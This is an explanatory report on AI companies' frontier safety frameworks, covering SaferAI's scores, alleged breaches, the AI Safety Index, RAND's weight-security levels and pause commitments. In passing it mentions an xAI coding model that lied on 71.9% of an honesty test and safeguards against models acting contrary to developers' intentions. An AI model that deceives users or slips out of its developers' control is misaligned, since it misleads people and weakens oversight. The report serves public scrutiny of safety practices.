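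The promise to share information is still hard to check. Companies said in Seoul that they would give trusted bodies, including their home governments, details they couldn't publish. OpenAI told the institute that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body of serious incidents. California law now requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

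Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum to tell one another about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying new capabilities. The forum announced in February 2026 that members had shared such information, but it didn't say which companies had done so or what kinds of incident they reported.

Companies have been slow to allow outside testing before release. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let Britain's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* notes that three of them had reportedly not given the institute access by late April 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic reached agreements with the American institute later that year, and by 2026 the Future of Life Institute was praising OpenAI's external testing. At least some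 companies therefore accepted a control that can delay a launch, but later than they had promised.

The most demanding promise companies made in Seoul was not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the limits they had set. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have since weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some now make a pause depend on what competitors do.

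## What frontier safety frameworks commit companies to

Twelve of the companies that made the Seoul promise have published safety frameworks. A framework can set firm limits or describe what the company might do. The difference matters because a framework should settle, before a dangerous model exists, when the company will add expensive safeguards or hold the model back.

### How a framework should work

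Suppose a company thinks a future model could help someone make a biological weapon. It first works out how that could happen, for instance which stages a novice can't manage alone. It then sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which ordinary protection would no longer be enough, and tests whether its models reach it. If a model does, the company adds safeguards, such as filters and tighter security, and checks that they work. It then decides whether to release the model, hold it back or stop developing it.

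*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the AI risk management nonprofit SaferAI, compares what the 12 companies wrote about these steps. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have revised their frameworks since the assessment, so some details below describe earlier versions.

Nine of the 12 companies watch for two to four kinds of danger, typically cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some explain in detail how the harm could come about; xAI, for example, lists five steps by which someone could use AI to make a biological or chemical weapon. But none of the 12 has a process for finding kinds of danger that aren't on its list. An earlier version of OpenAI's framework did set up a team effort to find new categories of risk, and it described the existing ones as "almost certainly not exhaustive".

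Thresholds range from fairly precise to almost empty. In the version of Anthropic's policy that METR quoted in March 2025, a model crossed one threshold if it could "significantly assist" people with a basic science education in making or using such weapons. Testers had to compare what attackers with funding and up to a year could do using the model with what they could do using the online resources of 2023. OpenAI set a numerical threshold for models that speed up AI research. A model crossed it if an advance the size of a new model generation took a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that pace lasted several months. Eight companies gave few figures or none, and many used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful".

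A threshold makes sense only if the company knows how much risk it will accept. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It doesn't state what chance of such harm would be too high, so its definition is compatible with a yearly chance of one in a hundred or one in a million. None of the other companies gives a probability either.

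Anthropic and the South Korean internet company Naver promised to test their models at set intervals and after large increases in computing power or performance. Seven companies promised no regular schedule. Testing can also come too late, because staff may use a model widely before its public release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers had finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. No other company in the institute's index disclosed when its outside testing took place relative to internal use.

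Amazon devotes nearly three pages to security and names the encryption standards it uses, while xAI wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". For safeguards against misuse, Google DeepMind describes measures that it "may include", and OpenAI lists "potential safeguards".

Companies are even vaguer about how they would know that a safeguard works. No company set a numerical target that testers could measure a safeguard against, such as a promise that fewer than 1% of attempts to trick a model into a forbidden answer will succeed.

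Ten of the 12 companies scored 50% or more for explaining how they will decide on a release, one of the best results in the study. But their procedures mainly establish who receives the test results and who decides. OpenAI's framework makes its leadership responsible for "all final decisions, including accepting residual risks", although the board can reverse them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and an officer responsible for the policy decide together. xAI "may temporarily fully shut down" a system if the risks are "material and unjustifiable", which leaves xAI to judge what is justifiable.

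### What SaferAI's scores measure

SaferAI scored each of the 12 companies on 65 criteria. A company got 0% on a criterion if its framework didn't mention the subject and 100% if it covered it in an exemplary way. A promise that the company "will" do something scored higher than a statement that it "may". SaferAI adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have managed serious risks for decades.

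| Part of the framework | Median company | Best company | Best passages of all 12 combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

The last column describes a hypothetical company that copied the highest-scoring passage any company has published on each criterion. It would score 54%, three times the median. No actual company scored close to that, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8%.

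The scores are low partly because the criteria are demanding. SaferAI calls them aspirational and doesn't expect a young industry to meet them all. Two researchers made the initial judgements and two others reviewed them, but someone else might reasonably give 25% where they gave 50%. SaferAI also discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates that came third with 24%. Because the criteria come from SaferAI's own earlier work, G42 had an obvious advantage.

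The 54% figure also shows only that companies can write such promises. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best passage came from a company outside the five leading developers, which SaferAI takes to be Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. Smaller companies may have found better methods, but SaferAI points out that they may also face less pressure to carry out their promises. A company can easily promise strict treatment of extremely capable models if it doesn't expect to build one soon.

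### Adoption problems and innovation problems

A missing commitment can mean that a company hasn't used an existing method, which SaferAI calls an adoption problem. It can also mean that nobody has developed a good method yet, which is an innovation problem.

Weak governance at AI companies seems to be a failure to adopt existing practices. Banks, airlines and nuclear plants have long had risk officers, internal auditors and board committees for risk, and AI companies could copy them without doing any research, but few have. The median score for having an executive risk officer is 0%, and only Anthropic documents such a position in detail. Seven companies scored 0% on internal audit, and only G42 has a formal management committee for risk.

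Safeguards against loss of control look more like an innovation problem. The median score is 6% and the best, OpenAI's, is 30%. OpenAI describes properties it wants a safe model to have, such as being unable to carry out tasks by itself, but gives no measurable standard. Google DeepMind says it is "actively researching approaches". This vagueness is easier to excuse because a company can't specify a method that its researchers haven't invented.

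SaferAI compares the median company's score with the score the companies' best passages would earn if combined. In governance the gap is 55 percentage points, so at least one company has written a good version of most provisions and the others haven't copied it. In risk analysis the gap is only 22 points because even the best passages score poorly.

This test can mislead, because a low best score may also mean that no company wanted to make the promise. All 12 companies scored 0% on committing to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference or suppression. The gap is therefore zero, which would suggest an innovation problem, but the promise needs no new science and would fit in one sentence. Companies that made it would lose control over bad news just before a launch. Similarly, no company scored more than 10% on searching for unlisted dangers, although researchers have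 published methods for doing so. Unwillingness may therefore explain more of the gaps than SaferAI's division suggests.

On governance, ten companies scored at least 50% for their release procedure, but only Microsoft reached 50% for internal audit, although the two take about the same effort to write down. Most release procedures confirm that executives decide, whereas an auditor or an independent risk officer might object to their decisions. The gap in scores is what one would expect if companies avoid controls that reduce their leaders' discretion. A company may have auditors that its framework doesn't mention, but it would have little reason to omit them.

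### Why security scores better than misuse safeguards

One result seems to go against the claim that companies favour cheap, visible controls. Protecting model weights is expensive and hard for outsiders to see, yet the best score for describing security measures is 74%, compared with 40% for safeguards against misuse, such as filters.

SaferAI suggests that security teams can borrow established methods from the rest of the computer industry, while misuse safeguards for AI have no such tradition. For example, the tools named by Amazon, which earned the 74%, include an encryption service that its own cloud business sells. A company can describe measures it already uses at very little cost, so the score is weak evidence that companies will pay for new ones.

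The contrast is also smaller for companies other than Amazon. Anthropic and OpenAI scored 40% on both kinds of safeguard. On security, Meta scored 10%, and xAI and Naver scored 0%. The best single description is therefore of security, but the typical company does not clearly describe security better than the other kind of safeguard.

Even so, the result fits the part of the claim about discretion, since security doesn't restrict what executives can release. A precise standard for misuse safeguards could stop a release if the model failed to meet it.

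### From "would" to "may"

A company can change its framework whenever it likes. xAI and Google DeepMind both did so during SaferAI's study, and each weakened some of its commitments.

xAI published a draft in February 2025 and a full version in August. In the draft it used "would" for its commitments, and in the final version it used "may" throughout. It had promised to have outside experts test its safeguards, but in August it wrote only that it "may" give such experts uncensored versions of its publications. It had also promised to notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases, and this became "we may notify". SaferAI lowered several of xAI's scores as a result.

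The final version, which xAI had promised under the Seoul agreement, was weaker than the February draft on the points that would have let outsiders check the company's work. Parts of the draft were themselves tentative. In a passage that METR quotes, xAI described thresholds and procedures that "could be used" to manage risk. It is also reasonable for a company to try out a promise in a draft and then drop it.

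Google DeepMind's changes are harder to explain as drafting, because the company was revising a finished framework. In version 2.0, it wrote that its safety case for a model (a structured, evidence-backed argument that the model is safe enough to use) "will be updated" as testing and its understanding of threats developed. Version 3.0 changed this to "may be updated if deemed necessary". Version 2.0 also gave twice the rate of 2020–2024 as an example of dangerously fast AI research, while version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates". It also replaced three named internal councils with an "appropriate governance function".

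A company might do more in practice than its framework requires, and some of the old promises may have been badly designed. Google DeepMind also broadened its framework, for example by adding harmful manipulation to the risks it covers. But neither company explained the weaker wording, so outsiders can't tell whether it had learned something or just wanted more freedom to act. By contrast, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, in February 2026, it published its reasons at length.

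The new Google DeepMind framework also lets the company argue that releasing a model adds little extra risk if a rival has already released a similar one. Under a related clause in its 2025 framework, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a competitor had built a dangerous model without equivalent protection. Meta's threshold applied only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe.

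These clauses have a real justification, since a company that holds back a model achieves little if anyone can get the same help elsewhere. But they also make each company's standard depend on the others'. If one developer releases a model with weak filters, a second can cite it to justify weakening its own, and a third can cite both. Each release may add only a little risk while the total keeps growing.

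### Alleged breaches

A framework can also fail because a company doesn't follow it. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes three cases in which The Midas Project, the watchdog group that graded the Seoul promises, believes this happened.

The clearest case is xAI's August 2025 framework, which set a definite limit. xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, an honesty test. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher thinks honesty matters more for such models because they act on a user's behalf. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%.

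In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for cybersecurity. According to Gallagher, that rating should have triggered safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developers' intentions, and OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. OpenAI replied that its framework was ambiguous and that these safeguards were meant only for models that could also work independently for long periods, an ability it said it had no robust way to test. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, concluded that the framework's text was not ambiguous.

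Google's framework requires a new evaluation when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google released a version of its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson told The Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and was therefore covered by the existing evaluation, and later added that Google had carried out further safety tests. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own evaluation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model, but Google hasn't confirmed this.

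All three accounts come from a group that campaigns against weak safety policies, and no independent body has ruled on them. They do show how much precise wording matters. Critics could accuse xAI with a single number because the company had published one. SaferAI scored xAI's safeguards at 5%, the lowest of all 12 companies, yet publishing that number made xAI easier to hold to account than many pages of general principles would have. A company that promises only "appropriate" measures can hardly break its promise, so counting alleged breaches would favor companies that make vague commitments.

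### What an auditor would check

An outside audit could settle some of these disputes. G42 promises one every year, and Anthropic promised one about every year in the version of its framework that SaferAI scored. But Anthropic limited its audits to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", and G42's are also meant to verify compliance. OpenAI promised outside tests of its security and safeguards but no audit of whether it follows its framework as a whole.

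An auditor who checks procedure can establish whether a company ran its tests on time and sent the results to the right people, but not whether the tests would have caught a dangerous model. Such an audit could have resolved the complaint about Google by showing which model was running and when the company tested it. It would have helped less in OpenAI's case, where the two sides disagree about what the rule requires.

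A company can also write a framework that is easy to pass. Gallagher argues that Anthropic did this with the Frontier Compliance Framework, a second, shorter document it wrote to satisfy a new California law. Gallagher says the document sorts risks into levels but attaches no binding safeguards to them, while the detailed promises stay in the voluntary policy. The Future of Life Institute quotes the document's precise definition of large-scale harm, which includes any incident that kills more than 50 people or does a billion dollars of damage. But a precise definition does little to constrain a company that can still choose how to respond to such harm.

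### Whether frameworks reduce risk

There is some evidence that frameworks affect what companies do. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models had crossed a threshold. That is how a promise of this form should work. But nobody knows whether they would have added the safeguards without a framework.

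Bengio and colleagues consider the frameworks' overall effect uncertain. Most frameworks are recent, companies publish little about how they apply them, and there are no standard outside audits. Frameworks also generally lack the explicit numerical risk limits used in aviation and nuclear power, and they concentrate on a few extreme dangers, so problems such as unlawful surveillance get less attention. Even so, they are the most detailed kind of voluntary risk management AI companies currently have.

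SaferAI acknowledges that, because it read only the frameworks, it may have underrated companies that do a lot of safety work but write little of it down, or overrated a company that does nothing beyond writing a good framework. It also assessed whether a company promises to do things such as set a threshold, not whether the threshold is in the right place, so a company could score well with a threshold so high that no model would reach it until it was too late.

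Some vagueness may also be sensible. AI changes quickly, and a company that fixed every detail of its safeguards in 2024 might now have to maintain methods that no longer work. SaferAI accepts that loose wording may suit a framework meant to help a company learn. Loose wording is a bigger problem if regulators and the public want to use the same document to hold the company to its commitments, a use some laws now rely on.

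This defence is a better reason to leave methods open than to leave results open. A company can leave its choice of filter open and still promise that an outside tester will confirm the result before release. It also doesn't need to know what next year's models will look like to name the person who may stop a launch. Uncertainty about the technology is a good reason to keep revising tests and safeguards, but it doesn't explain why so few companies have an internal auditor.

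### The AI Safety Index

The broadest comparison of companies' safety practices is the Future of Life Institute's index of July 2026, which grades nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute used public evidence and a questionnaire, which five of the companies answered. Seven outside graders, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the governance researcher Robert Trager, each graded the areas they knew best and could weight the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the area grades to get each company's overall score.

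Anthropic came first with 2.66 points, where 4.0 is an A, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. Mistral came last with 0.33. The institute publishes letter grades for each area but no points. Its own conversion scale, on which a B is 3.0, a B- 2.7 and so on down to 0 for an F, gives these averages for the nine companies:

| Area | Best grade | Companies with an F | Average points |
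|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | B+ | 0 | 1.60 |
| Current harms | B- | 2 | 1.28 |
| Safety frameworks | B- | 2 | 1.23 |
| Risk assessment | C+ | 4 | 0.99 |
| Governance and accountability | B | 4 | 0.97 |
| Existential safety | D+ | 6 | 0.40 |

Existential safety here means preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, including plans and research for keeping it under control.

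The averages are slightly too low because the institute seems to round its letter grades down. Anthropic's score of 2.66 appears as a C+ (2.3), although it is much closer to a B- (2.7). The published overall scores average 1.27, while the letter grades for the six areas average 1.08. Small differences in the table are therefore not meaningful, but rounding can't explain the gap between the highest and lowest areas. Even if rounding had lowered every existential safety grade as much as possible, that area's true average would be just under 1.0, still well below information sharing.

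The Future of Life Institute is also inconsistent about its letter grades. OpenAI's 2.28 is a C in the table of results and a C+ in the text below it. According to the summary, no company exceeds a C- for existential safety, although the highest grade is a D+. The institute's web page for the index describes a scale without pluses or minuses. These inconsistencies don't change the ranking, but they are a reason to rely on the points rather than on any single letter.

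The order of the areas resembles the pattern in SaferAI's scores. Companies do best at sharing information and worse at giving anyone the power to restrain them. They do worst in an area where much of the science doesn't exist yet. However, the two sources aren't fully independent, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence to grade frameworks. The specialists may also have graded some areas more strictly than others, since a C for sharing information and a C for controlling future AI don't measure the same thing.

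The institute acknowledges that it can't assess how much companies invest in protecting their model weights, because they rarely disclose it. A company could therefore spend heavily on security without raising its grade. It could raise its grade by publishing the standing instructions it gives its chatbot, signing a European code of practice or answering the institute's questionnaire, all of which are indicators in the area of information sharing.

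If companies cared a lot about the index, it could push them towards visible work, much as BP's bonuses did, but there is little sign that they all do. xAI didn't return the questionnaire this time, although doing so would have been one of the easiest ways to improve its grade, and its overall score fell to an F.

The institute looks at how companies assess their models' cyber risks instead of how they secure the model weights. Those assessments can show whether a model would help a criminal break into a bank, but not how hard it would be to break into the developer and steal the model.

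## Protecting model weights from theft

Weight security is costly, slow and hard for outsiders to see, and it had the lowest average score of the eight White House promises. But if a developer neglects it, a single theft can make most of the developer's other safeguards useless.

### What a thief avoids

Suppose a customer asks a chatbot for help making a nerve agent. The request goes to the developer's servers, where one filter checks the question and another checks the answer. The developer can log the conversation and close the account. If the customer finds a trick that fools the filters, the developer can retrain them. Anthropic aims to do this within days or weeks, according to its report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

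Someone who steals the weights and runs the model on other computers avoids all of this, because the filters, logs and accounts are on the developer's servers. This is why even perfect filters didn't prevent theft in the earlier example with two routes to harm. The stolen model is still trained to refuse dangerous requests, but Anthropic thinks that people with the weights could probably undo this easily with further training. The developer can't repair or recall the stolen copy.

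Stealing a model is also far cheaper than building one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites a reported cost of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and estimates that running a model costs less than half a cent per 750 words or so. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently.

This protection is worth having only while the weights are secret. If the developer publishes them, guarding its own copies achieves nothing.

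### RAND's five levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and staff at frontier AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. These range from cracking a password to bribing an employee or breaking in with weapons. RAND then defined five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the last. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

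| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Two-step logins, regular software updates, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Restricted software for using the weights, approval by more than one person, two independent layers of security |
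| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations | Isolated storage, limits on data flow built into hardware, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access, eight independent layers |

Good security in one area doesn't make up for a gap in another. A company that guards its main copy of the weights well can still lose them through a less secure copy elsewhere. In the talk *Security*, given after RAND's report came out, Lisa Thiergart said weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops, though this would probably become less common. A company that allows this doesn't meet even RAND's SL2 benchmark.

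RAND describes lost productivity as the main drawback of the higher levels. At SL4, a company can no longer trust ordinary software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points, so it may have to change how it sets up its data centres. At SL5, engineers couldn't connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix an urgent fault. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. It said some of the work might take years and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies.

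The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some wanted to let at most a few dozen people access the weights, which others considered unnecessary or impractical. The upper levels are therefore expert judgements about what would work, and are less certain than the scale makes them look.

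The experts overwhelmingly supported confidential computing, which protects data even while a chip is processing it. They saw it as the next big step for weight security, although it wasn't ready for everyday use in mid-2024. More recently, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has begun to turn RAND's top security level into requirements for AI data centres, with an emphasis on keeping researchers productive.

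### What companies claimed in 2025

By the summer of 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all acknowledged that their most capable models might help amateurs make biological weapons. Each company then had to show that its filters would stop people from misusing the public service and that its security would stop them from stealing the model.

| Company | What it published about filters | What it claimed about weight security |
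|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A description of its filters and evidence from tests | Protection against organised criminals and corporate spies, but not against some insiders or targeted state attacks |
| OpenAI | A description of its filters and evidence from tests | That it had reduced the risk enough, without naming the attackers it could stop |
| Google DeepMind | Almost no detail | SL2 |
| xAI | That it had filters, but little about how they worked | Protection against motivated attackers other than states, with no supporting evidence |

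Google DeepMind's claim of SL2 security is the easiest to believe because it is the most modest. But SL2 is not designed to stop a criminal syndicate, which could steal a model and publish it. xAI claimed stronger security but gave outsiders no reason to believe it.

The two companies that published good evidence about their filters published much less about security. Anyone with an account can try to trick a filter, and Anthropic pays outsiders who succeed, but detailed results of attacks on a company's security could help a thief, so the difference is partly unavoidable. Still, OpenAI could at least have named the kinds of attacker it had prepared for, as Anthropic did.

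Anthropic reported that it had introduced more than 100 new security controls and that 5.2% of its employees worked in security or related jobs, near the bottom of the 5–10% it had expected to need. Its filters mainly required extra computing power, an increase the company described as moderate.

### The insiders Anthropic excluded

Anthropic's standard for these protections is AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). One part covers filters and similar safeguards, and another covers weight security. Anthropic first applied the standard to Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025.

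Eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the security part. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for or under pressure from a foreign government. The new version excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated insiders". Anthropic called this a minor revision in its list of policy changes.

The word "sophisticated" is misleading here. Anthropic applies it to any insider who has access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. A researcher with routine access therefore counts as "sophisticated" even if they know little about hacking, while a skilled hacker in the finance department without such access counts as "basic". Anthropic didn't say how many employees fell into each group.

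In the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic said that models at this level didn't warrant protection against the excluded insiders, because the weapons threat it had in mind involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It also argued that the risks from a model able to do a junior researcher's job didn't depend on theft.

This makes sense if the thief keeps the model or sells it to a single buyer, since thousands of amateurs would not have access to it. But the thief could publish the weights, or the buyer could lose control of them. A model that can do research might also help a less careful developer catch up.

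The exclusion also makes Anthropic's claim about criminals harder to accept, because criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account. If an employee with the right access could steal the weights, a gang that had taken over that employee's computer might be able to steal them too. RAND points out that measures against insiders also reduce the risk from outsiders who pose as insiders.

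Anthropic has partly addressed the risk of theft. Employees need a physical security key, a stated reason and a second person's approval to access the weights, and their permission soon expires. Hijacking one account is therefore probably not enough to get the weights.

The timing suggests that Anthropic lowered the requirement because it couldn't meet it, but it could also have met the old one with temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep. Holden Karnofsky, who had joined the company that January to work mainly on this policy, later said that staff disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought it should stop even skilled technical employees with authorised access to the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought the aim had always been lower.

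Whatever its reason, Anthropic narrowed the security requirement just before it took effect, while the same revision left its filter requirements, which it met in full, unchanged. This is only one case, but it is consistent with the idea that companies facing a deadline weaken the most demanding controls first.

### Limiting how fast data can leave

Model weights are easier to protect from theft because they are large. RAND estimated that the largest models of 2024 took up terabytes, while a typical chatbot answer takes up a few kilobytes. Egress bandwidth controls use this difference by limiting how fast data can leave the part of the network that holds the weights.

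Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte. At one gigabyte per second, a thief could copy them out in about 17 minutes. At one megabyte per second, it would take more than 11 days, which gives security staff much more time to notice the unusual traffic and block it. Limiting the transfer rate can work even if the thief has already got past the company's other defences.

Legitimate work also sends data out, including answers to customers and files that researchers need, so a tight limit can get in the way. A looser limit gives security staff less time. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits could be extremely useful without much disruption. Others thought they would severely harm legitimate work and still not stop a theft.

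RAND includes limits on outgoing data, built into hardware, at SL4. Anthropic introduced a version in 2025 that it called preliminary, and expects eventually to make the limits strict enough that stealing the weights before anyone notices would be very difficult. The company says the work has already made it better at detecting and responding to attacks, because it had to find out how data was leaving its systems in order to set limits.

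These controls can't protect information that takes up little space. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the methods and know-how that make models better, some of which a person could pass on in a short conversation. It lists 44 ways to steal them and proposes a separate five-level scale. A foreign government that learned a company's training methods might build a similar model without stealing any weights.

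### Can weight security get too much attention?

Karnofsky thinks Anthropic may have concentrated too much on protecting weights. The ASL-3 standard led the company to build up its security team, which he welcomes, but also to focus on a handful of measures, especially egress controls. He worries that it may have underinvested in the "unsexy" side of security, the many small improvements that protect against a wide range of attacks, including ones that have nothing to do with weights.

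Karnofsky earlier urged companies to prioritise weight security, and accepts some responsibility for the emphasis on it. He still considers weight security extremely important and thinks egress controls are a fairly good bet. But protecting weights from the strongest attackers has turned out to be harder than he expected, so the same effort might achieve more elsewhere.

RAND's interviews give this view some support. The experts differed about which measures contributed most, but they overwhelmingly agreed that it is important to have modern, well-run basic systems that let a security team see and control what is happening. These systems protect the weights too, because a thief who gets in through an outdated laptop may be able to move from there to the weights.

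People can easily confuse the aim of preventing theft with a particular measure that serves it. If installing software updates promptly prevents more thefts per dollar than egress controls do, a company should pay for the updates first.

Ordinary security work is also less noticeable than a new invention. In its 2025 report, Anthropic gave egress controls more space than any other security measure and only summarised many of the standard ones because professionals already knew them. A security team that needs to impress executives or the public may be similarly drawn to new measures.

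But Karnofsky's worry is one person's impression from inside the company. Anthropic hasn't published how it divided its security budget, so outsiders can't check whether routine work suffered. The company may also have needed a specific goal to get the extra security staff at all.

### From a commitment to a recommendation

A state can spend far more than a criminal gang on stealing a particular model. Anthropic's older policy implied that the company would protect its weights against states once its models became capable enough. In February 2026, the company replaced this with a recommendation to the whole industry, in a wider revision that also dropped its promise to pause.

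According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's old policy was to begin with strong protection, which it could lower if competitors didn't do the same. Under the new policy, it begins with weaker protection and will strengthen it if competitors strengthen theirs or if Anthropic has a clear lead. Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current version, took effect in July. It recommends security roughly at SL4 both for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons and for models that could automate the work of top research teams. For the second group, Anthropic's own plan includes "moonshot R&D for security", ambitious research into stopping the world's best-resourced attackers, which it had started by April.

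Even if every company followed the recommendation, it might not be enough. Anthropic wants developers of the most capable models to show that theft won't help anyone cause a catastrophe, even users backed by the strongest states. But RAND designed SL4 to stop most of these states' standard operations. It designed SL5 to stop their top-priority operations, which would probably include stealing a model that could automate AI research.

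Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that the danger depends on what all developers do. It says that if one company pauses development to build strong defences while the others continue, the least careful companies will set the pace. This argument has some force for theft, because a state that can't steal one company's model may steal a similar one from a competitor. It is weaker when one company is well ahead, because its model is then the most worth stealing.

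### Too difficult, or already late?

Karnofsky's main argument for the change is that time was short. In February 2026, Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would reach the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect the weights from states by then without pausing development or restricting the models so much that the effect would be similar.

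The distant goal also left staff with little useful work to do. According to Karnofsky, they could gamble on long shots, or make gradual improvements and hope that the requirement didn't apply soon. The requirement created pressure to conclude that a model had not reached a threshold, because admitting that it had could seriously damage the company. A requirement that nobody can meet may make a company's risk assessments less honest.

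People who want companies to prepare now also argue from the fact that strong protection takes years to build. In 2024, RAND called for investment "starting today". It generally advises companies to complete one security level before spending heavily on the next, but says those that need to rise several levels within a few years may have to start the slowest measures while still working on the easier ones.

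Sella Nevo, one of the researchers behind RAND's scale, proposes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that the United States make a concentrated national effort to reach the top level. This fits RAND's view that companies probably can't get there alone. A former member of Anthropic's security team argues in the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* that the problem is solvable but that companies' incentives make it harder.

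These positions are more compatible than they look. Karnofsky objects to a company promising by itself to have the protection ready at a particular threshold, while Nevo wants work on the protection to begin. A company could start the work without making the promise, and Anthropic's research projects are a step in that direction.

The harder question is whether those projects are large enough. Anthropic describes its safety goals as public targets, not firm commitments. Williams and Freund suggest it could have promised the projects a minimum number of staff or amount of money. Without such a figure, outsiders can't tell whether the projects are a serious attempt to protect the weights or a small research programme that is unlikely to produce anything in time.

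Data centres seem the most urgent part. RAND expects the highest security levels to require changes in how companies build data centres. A company that leaves these changes out of its current building plans may make SL5 more expensive for years, even if its research succeeds.

In 2025, the other companies' published plans were less ambitious or less specific. Google DeepMind planned for at most SL4, and only for AI that could fully automate AI research at a competitive cost. OpenAI said it would write a stricter standard later, and xAI said nothing about stronger security in the future. Companies still disclose so little about their security that outsiders can't tell which RAND level any of them has reached.

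Companies could reveal more about how well they protect their weights without helping thieves. RAND's SL4 already includes trial attempts to steal the weights. An outside team could try to steal fake weights, and the company could then publish only what kind of attacker the team imitated and whether the team succeeded.

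## Promises to stop training or release

Strong protection against theft may take years to build, and a model dangerous enough to need it could be ready sooner. In a pause commitment, a company promises that if a model reaches a capability threshold before the required safeguards are ready, the company will stop training or releasing models until they are.

### How a pause commitment should work

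Suppose a developer promises not to sell any model that could help someone make a biological weapon until outside testers can no longer get past the model's filters. It plans to launch a new model in June. In May, tests show that the model could help someone make such a weapon, and the outside testers are still getting past the filters. The developer then holds the model back and moves engineers onto the filters. If the promise also covers training, the developer stops making the model more capable.

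The developer makes this rule before it knows what it will lose by following it. By May it has paid for the training, customers are waiting and a competitor may be about to launch, so the developer's leaders have strong reasons to read an unclear test result as a pass. The promise makes that harder because anyone can compare their decision with it.

Few controls are more burdensome for a developer than a promise to stop training or release. The developer loses the income from the new model while still paying for its staff and data centres. It also loses ground to competitors, since a company that is two months ahead and pauses for six will end up four months behind. And its leaders lose the freedom to decide for themselves when they would most want it.

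A voluntary promise constrains a company less than it seems to, because the company can rewrite it. The promise is binding only if revising it costs more than keeping it. Suppose a pause would cost $2 billion and openly breaking the promise would cost $3 billion in lost trust. A company that cared only about money would pause if those were its only choices. But if it could revise its policy a few months earlier, at a cost of $500 million in bad publicity, it would do that instead.

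### When competitors don't pause

Competition makes pausing harder. Suppose two equally advanced developers, A and B, each have a model whose safeguards aren't ready. The table gives invented values for each outcome, counting both money and safety, with A's first.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A continues** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing too and 4 by continuing. If B continues, A gets 0 by pausing and 1 by continuing. Whatever B does, A does better by continuing, and the same is true for B. So both continue and get 1 each, though they would get 3 each if both paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If A promises to pause regardless, B still does better by continuing, and A ends up with 0.

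Now suppose A promises to pause only while B does, and can see whether B is still training. B can no longer get 4, because A will resume training as soon as B breaks the agreement. B gets 3 by joining the pause and 1 by refusing, so it joins.

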